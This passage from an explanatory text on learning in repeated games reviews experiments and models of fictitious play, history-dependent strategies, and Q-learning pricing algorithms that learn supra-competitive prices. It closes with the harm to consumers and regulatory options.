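As learning theory predicts, subjects chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high pay. But Dumb's share of choices tended to rise over time in every treatment instead of falling towards zero, and Cason and colleagues estimate that it would level off at about 22 per cent in the unstable game with high pay. In the stable game, subjects chose Dumb slightly less often, not more often, when pay was higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experiments with three-action games had found no strong difference between stable and unstable equilibria.

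In each round, subjects also stated how likely they thought each of their partner's actions was. For 92 of the 144 subjects, the model that best fitted these beliefs was one that weights all the partner's past actions equally, as in classical fictitious play. But subjects' choices followed their stated beliefs only loosely, so they were not simply fictitious players. In the unstable game, they chose Dumb 41 per cent of the time when it was the best reply to their stated beliefs, and 26 per cent of the time when it wasn't.

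Cason and colleagues also fitted Camerer and Ho's hybrid model, in which the weight on unplayed actions is 1 for fictitious play and 0 for reinforcement. The estimates were between 0 and 0.11, so by this measure the subjects were much closer to reinforcement, although they had enough information to calculate forgone payoffs. This conflicts with the market-entry results, where subjects with similar information relied on forgone payoffs.

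The fitted model also implies that the subjects responded weakly to payoffs. In the unstable game, the equilibrium is unstable only if 1/η exceeds about 0.17 per franc, but the estimates lay between 0.01 and 0.07. At values that low, the equilibrium of the smoothed game should have been stable in all four treatments, so the model alone can't explain why the subjects played Dumb so much less often in one of them.

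## Learners whose strategies depend on history

The learning rules considered so far mostly use the past to estimate how good each action is. A player can also react to the past directly, for instance by cooperating only if its partner cooperated in the last round. The last outcome then serves as a state, and the player keeps a separate strategy for each state. With two players and two actions each, there are four possible last outcomes, so a player with one round of memory has 16 pure plans, plus a choice of opening action.

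Strategies that depend on history let players threaten and reward one another, which supports the many equilibria of the folk theorem. One round of memory can be enough for patient players to sustain these equilibria, according to a result by Barlo and others that Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) cite in *Learning to Charge More*. The folk theorem describes which equilibria exist, but not which of them learners will reach. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) study that question for Q-learning and gradient methods in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*.

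### Cooperation with one round of memory

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the Bush–Mosteller example, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose both players use grim trigger, a plan that cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and otherwise defects. A player who defects once then earns 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, because neither player cooperates again. If the discount factor is γ, cooperating is at least as good when

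3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be at least 1/3. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect too. In the earlier dilemma with a degrading environment, the environment punished defection. Here the players do it themselves.

Under grim trigger, one tremble ends cooperation until both players happen to cooperate by mistake in the same round. Win-stay, lose-shift is more forgiving. It cooperates if the players' last actions matched and defects if they differed, so after a single mistake both players defect for one round and then cooperate again. The table compares these plans, assuming that both players use the same one.

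| Plan | Cooperates after | Equilibrium without trembles if | Rounds of mutual cooperation at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | nothing | always | 0.0025% |
| Grim trigger | mutual cooperation | γ ≥ 1/3 | 0.25% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | mutual cooperation or mutual defection | γ ≥ 1/2 | 98% |

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium, and learners may end up there. Chica and colleagues describe work by Bertrand and others on Q-learners with one round of memory. If both players share one table of values and start with optimistic estimates, they can learn win-stay, lose-shift instead of permanent defection.

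### Q-learners that set prices

Economists became interested in such learners because firms increasingly let software set their prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether pricing programs could learn to collude without being told to and without communicating. They count high prices as collusion only if the firms also reward each other for keeping prices high and punish price cuts.

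They simulated two firms with similar but not identical products. Each firm could choose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the equilibrium of the one-round game to just above the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit. The state was the pair of prices from the last round, so there were 225 states. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each price a in each state s. After charging a, earning u and arriving in state s′, it changes that one estimate to

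(1 − ε) · Q(s, a) + ε · [u + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over all prices a′ available next. Each firm had 3,375 estimates and updated one per round, so learning was slow. The discount factor was 0.95.

In round t, a firm chose a random price with probability λ = e^(−βt) and otherwise the price with the highest estimate. With β = 4 × 10^(−6), the probability of choosing at random was 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and 1.8 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of ε and β, with 1,000 runs of each. They stopped a run once both firms' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

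Nearly all runs settled. For every combination of settings, the firms' average profits were between 70 and 90 per cent of the way from the one-shot equilibrium level to the full monopoly level. For closer study, the researchers chose ε = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10^(−6), which gave an average of 85 per cent. In 64 per cent of these runs the prices became constant, and in most of the others they alternated between two levels or followed a longer cycle.

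To test whether a punishment scheme supported the high prices, the researchers forced one firm to cut its price after learning had finished. The rival cut its price too, and both firms then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The punishment was temporary, unlike in grim trigger. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, low prices triggered similar price wars in a market where random demand could also depress prices. The firms therefore sometimes punished each other when demand was weak and neither had deviated.

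### Have the learners finished learning?

High prices can also arise because the programs never learn that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues took this objection seriously because an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak had found even larger departures from competition among learners that had no memory or gave no weight to future rewards. Such learners can't sustain collusion as an equilibrium, so the result suggested a failure to learn.

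Their own learners did better in these tests. Without memory, they earned profits only slightly above the competitive level. When the discount factor γ fell to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, and the coarse price grid could account for up to 12 of those 16 points. At the settings chosen for closer study, each firm's strategy was an exact best response to the other's in about half of the runs. On average, a firm could have gained only 0.2 per cent by changing its strategy. A failure to notice profitable price cuts does not easily explain these results, at least for learners that explore this much.

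Shorter exploration can produce high prices for the other reason, which is that firms lock in to them. Chica and colleagues analyse Q-learners that choose by softmax until a fixed round and by the highest estimate from then on. Suppose every firm charged a high price in the previous round and estimates that charging it again is best. If the firms keep charging it, their estimate of its value approaches u/(1 − γ), where u is the profit per round and γ is the discount factor. They will never switch as long as this limit is at least as high as their estimates for all other prices in that state. Those other estimates stay the same, however wrong they are, because the firms no longer try those prices.

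We can calculate the probability of one route to this outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the players' first state is a mismatch and all their estimates are zero, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and an entropy weight η of 0.2. The first two choices in the exploration phase are coin tosses. If both players cooperate each time, the estimated value of cooperation rises while that of defection stays at zero. In a phase of more than about 20 rounds, they have a 3.7 per cent chance of cooperating throughout and a 0.4 per cent chance of defecting throughout. In either case they keep playing the same action after exploration ends, so the same mechanism can produce collusion or competition.

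Chica and colleagues prove that lock-in has a positive probability for any number of firms and prices, but the minimum probability their theorem guarantees is very small. With two firms and 15 prices, that minimum is at most 1 in 50,625, because the proof covers only runs in which the firms charge the same price in every round of exploration. A second theorem, for random starting estimates, applies only if the step sizes sum to less than 1/4 over the exploration phase, which limits the phase to one round at ε = 0.15.

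In a later paper, Calvano and co-authors call high prices "genuine" collusion if punishments support them and "spurious" if the programs have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Longer exploration makes collusion more likely to be genuine, because once a program has tried undercutting many times, a high price can survive only if rivals' reactions made undercutting look unprofitable. Consistent with this, Calvano and co-authors found equilibrium play more often when exploration faded slowly.

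Exploration that fades this way eventually stops with probability one, because the expected number of random choices is finite (about 250,000 per firm at β = 4 × 10^(−6)). After its last random choice, a firm can lock in a strategy. The firms may still have poor estimates for states they rarely visited, which helps explain why their plans were very rarely best responses in all 225 states.

Evidence on continued exploration is scarcer and mostly concerns learners without memory. Chica and colleagues report a result by Dolgopolov (2024) on Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. As experimentation becomes rare, memoryless players using softmax choice can cooperate in the long run only if they learn fast enough. Chica and colleagues also describe work by Banchio and Mantegazza, in which learners that rarely explore make correlated errors and keep returning to high prices together, so a small amount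 of continued exploration does not guarantee competition. Asker and others found that programs that updated only their value estimate for the price they had charged could keep prices near the monopoly level, whereas programs that also updated their estimates for other prices, using the profits those would have earned, priced competitively.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies a simpler procedure, in which firms first post random prices, then repeatedly estimate demand with a wrong model and choose the price that model implies is best. If their random prices were similar enough, they all end up charging more than the competitive price, even though no firm punishes another for undercutting it. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence that firms have learned to threaten punishment.

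A separate objection is that learning takes a long time. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, firms with settings at the middle of the grid needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, though the researchers acknowledge that the time scale is an open question.

Short experiments can make players look more competitive than they would be after more rounds. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, by Friedman, Huck and colleagues, people repeatedly chose how much to produce and saw only everyone's quantities and payoffs. Within 50 rounds they competed so hard that prices approached marginal cost. After about 100 rounds they started to produce less. In sessions of 1,200 rounds, their output kept falling, to below the one-shot equilibrium level.

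### When learners cannot stay at the one-shot equilibrium

In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2024) asks whether learners could settle on the competitive outcome. In his model, two firms play a repeated Cournot game, in which each chooses a quantity and the market price tends to fall as total output rises. The one-shot equilibrium is the pair of quantities at which neither firm could raise its profit in a single round by changing its own quantity.

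The firms are actor–critic learners. Each keeps one quantity for every state and moves it a small step towards the quantity with the highest estimated long-run value. The steps shrink over time, but the random noise that enters each step does not fade, so the firms keep experimenting. Possnig proves that such learners have a positive probability of converging to any stable equilibrium of their average motion and zero probability of converging to a linearly unstable one. Reinforcers, by contrast, can get stuck at corners where there is no noise.

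If the firms ignore the past, they learn the one-shot equilibrium. If they condition on a state, the result depends on how that state changes. Possnig compares two kinds of state, each with two values, A and B:

- Under the last-price state, the firms are in A after a low price and in B after a high price.
- Under the direction-switching state, a low price moves the firms from A to B or from B to A, and a high price leaves them where they are.

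To see what the second kind does, suppose the firms begin at the one-shot quantities in both states, then by chance produce slightly less in A and slightly more in B. Profits are now higher in A, so each firm wants to stay there and cuts its output in A further to make a low price less likely. In B, each firm wants a low price, because that would return them to A, so it produces more. The difference in output between the two states can therefore grow without any further chance changes.

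When the state is the last price, this feedback is missing. A low price leads to A whether the firms are now in A or in B, so wanting to reach A gives them the same reason to change output in both states and can't make the two quantities diverge.

Possnig turns this into an exact condition. Let r be the change in a firm's best one-shot quantity when its rival produces one unit more. The one-shot equilibrium is unstable if and only if

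|r + γ · (P′_AB + P′_BA)/[1 − γ + γ(P_AB + P_BA)] · u₂/u₁₁| > 1.

P_AB is the probability of moving from A to B, P_BA is the probability of moving from B to A, and a prime marks the rate of change as output rises. u₂ is the effect of the rival's output on the firm's profit, and u₁₁ is the curvature of that profit in the firm's own output. Under the last-price state, P_AB and P_BA always sum to 1, so their rates of change cancel. The condition then reduces to |r| > 1, which does not hold under standard assumptions about the market. Under the direction-switching state, both probabilities equal the chance of a low price, so their rates of change add together.

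The effect has to be strong, though. Suppose the expected price falls linearly with total output near the equilibrium and marginal cost is constant, so that r = −1/2. For very patient firms, the one-shot equilibrium is unstable only if a 1 per cent increase in total output raises the probability of a low price by more than 6 per cent, for instance from 10 per cent to over 10.6 per cent.

For a class of markets with patient enough firms, Possnig shows that the one-shot equilibrium is unstable under a direction-switching state and that a collusive equilibrium exists. In the collusive equilibrium, firms produce less than the one-shot quantity in one state and more in the other. Under the last-price state, the same markets have no symmetric equilibrium other than the one-shot equilibrium. In a simulation in Possnig's 2023 version of *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, learners that start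 close to the one-shot equilibrium leave it and end up near the collusive one.

Firms might not learn to collude even if the one-shot equilibrium is unstable. The collusive equilibrium must also be stable, and the learners might follow a cycle instead. The theorem also assumes that the firms' value estimates become accurate fast enough as the steps shrink, and Possnig acknowledges that basic Q-learning does not meet this requirement. Still, the theorem shows that high prices need not come from exploration that stopped too early, because in some markets continued experimentation prevents the firms from settling on the competitive outcome.

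### Exploring less when things go well

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) also have players experiment continually, but each player's rate of experimentation depends on how well that player is doing. Yang and Wu (2025) introduced this idea for one-shot games in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, and Wang and Wu extended it to games with states and to strategies that depend on history.

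Each player has a belief about what the others do in every state. Learning proceeds in long blocks of rounds, called epochs:

1. All players hold their strategies fixed for the whole epoch and record what they observe, which may be the others' actions or only noisy signals of them.
2. At the end, each player decides at random whether to test its belief against this record.
3. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player still draws a new one with probability λ^(f(V)), where λ is a small number, V is the long-run payoff the player expects and f is a positive, increasing function.
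4. Each player adopts a smoothed best response to its current belief, with a small reward for randomness.

Since λ is below 1, a player that expects a higher payoff explores less. At λ = 0.01 and f(V) = V, the probability of exploring after a passed test is 1 in 10,000 if V = 2 and 1 in a million if V = 3.

When all beliefs are nearly correct, every player plays nearly a best response to what the others actually do, so the players are at an approximate equilibrium. If a player's belief is clearly wrong, a test will soon reject it. As λ goes to zero, the players therefore spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria.

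How long the players stay at an equilibrium depends on the least satisfied player, who is the most likely to explore. A single exploration can be enough to make them leave, because the explorer may draw a new belief and behave so differently that everyone's beliefs fail their tests. All the players then draw new beliefs and can reach any equilibrium. Equilibria therefore differ mainly in how hard they are to leave, and the hardest to leave is the one where the least satisfied player's payoff is highest. Wang and Wu prove this with the kind of trees used earlier to find stochastically stable profiles.

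In the example game, with f(V) = V and λ = 0.01, each tested belief leads to exploration with probability 10^(−8) at (A,A) and 10^(−6) at (B,B). The players therefore stay at (A,A) about 100 times as long as at (B,B), so this learning rule selects the better equilibrium.

Pradelski and Young's rule selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff, because an outcome lasts only if all players accept it. Wang and Wu's rule favours the equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff, because one dissatisfied player is enough to end an outcome. It would therefore favour an equilibrium that gives two players 3 each over one that gives them 10 and 2.

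The players can also use different functions f, and the one who explores more readily gains an advantage. In the earlier Battle of the Sexes, players 1 and 2 earn 1.5 and 1 at one equilibrium and 1 and 2 at the other. With f(V) = V for both players, the lowest payoff is 1 at both equilibria, so they are about equally hard to leave. If player 1 uses V/2 instead, the lowest transformed payoff is 0.75 at the first equilibrium and 0.5 at the second, and the players favour the first, which player 1 prefers. With smooth Q-learners, by contrast, heavy exploration by one player favoured the other player.

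### Longer memory and collusion

Wang and Wu define the state of a repeated game as the last L public signals. A player with a longer memory can ignore the oldest signal, so every approximate equilibrium with L rounds of memory remains available with L + 1, and new ones may appear. Since the rule selects the equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff, longer memory may raise that minimum but cannot lower it. This holds for the payoffs that players expect given their beliefs, and actual payoffs may differ slightly.

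Wang and Wu then apply the rule to Cournot competition. They assume that the one-shot equilibrium is strict and that some other combination of quantities would give every firm a higher profit. They prove that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive if the firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe quantities accurately enough, and if the learning parameters suit the game. Here, an outcome is collusive if the least profitable firm's average profit is higher than the lowest profit any firm earns at the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms have identical costs, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest they could earn by all producing the same quantity.

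The proof uses a plan that supports collusion. The firms produce the collusive quantities until a signal indicates that a firm has deviated, then return to the one-shot quantities for a fixed number of rounds. This punishment must last long enough to outweigh the gain from deviating.

Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus total output. At the one-shot equilibrium each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If each produces 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. A firm that cheats earns at most 20.25 by producing 4.5. It gains 2.25 in that round and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds of memory are enough to deter cheating if γ is above about 0.67 and the firms observe quantities exactly. Repeating the one-shot equilibrium forever is also an equilibrium, but learners who follow Wang and Wu's rule leave it more readily because they earn less there.

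### What the guarantee requires

A firm is unlikely to meet these conditions by accident. To calculate best responses, it must know its own payoff function and how actions affect the signals. All firms must start and end their epochs together. They must also restart the game several times within an epoch, each time with an empty history, because otherwise they would play the opening rounds only once and could not test their beliefs about how the others play them. These restarts affect only data collection, since the firms still value their profits as if the game went on forever.

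Test errors must also be rarer than any exploration that matters, or mistaken rejections would determine which equilibrium the players leave. For the example game with λ = 0.01 and f(V) = V, Yang and Wu's theorem requires an error rate below 10^(−16). By their formula, detecting a belief that is only 0.05 outside the permitted error takes about 60,000 rounds. Since players at (B,B) stay there for at least 500,000 epochs on average, leaving would take over 10^10 rounds. Choosing f(V) = V/10 would make exploration much more frequent, but the players would stay at (A,A) only about 1.6 times as long as at (B,B).

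Each player must also be able to behave in a way that proves everyone else's beliefs wrong, and the signals must be informative enough to reveal the change. The number of histories is another obstacle. With 15 actions per firm and exact observation, two firms with two rounds of memory need beliefs for 50,851 histories, and a third round multiplies that number by about 225. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method requires coordination and does not scale well. They show that this way of exploring favours collusion, but not that existing pricing software explores this way.

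### Better for the players, worse for their customers

In the example game, moving from (B,B) to (A,A) helped both players and harmed nobody. In a market, however, customers are not players, so their losses do not affect what the firms learn. When the two firms above each cut their output from 4 to 3, they each earn 2 more per round. Their customers buy 6 units instead of 8 and pay 6 per unit instead of 4. The difference between what the goods are worth to the customers and what they pay falls from 32 to 18, a loss of 14, which exceeds the firms' combined gain of 4.

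Chica and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which found that pricing software raised margins only where a station had competitors. This is consistent with the software learning to compete less, but Assad and others could not observe what it had learned.

Under US law, as Chica and colleagues describe it, collusion requires an agreement, so firms whose programs reach high prices without communicating generally do nothing illegal. Testing whether the programs punish rivals would catch only some cases, because programs may settle on a high price without ever learning to punish. Regulators could instead look at how the programs learn and what they observe. In *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, Possnig (2026) uses his approach to assess two such policies: limiting the data that pricing algorithms receive and requiring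 competition among the companies that supply the algorithms.
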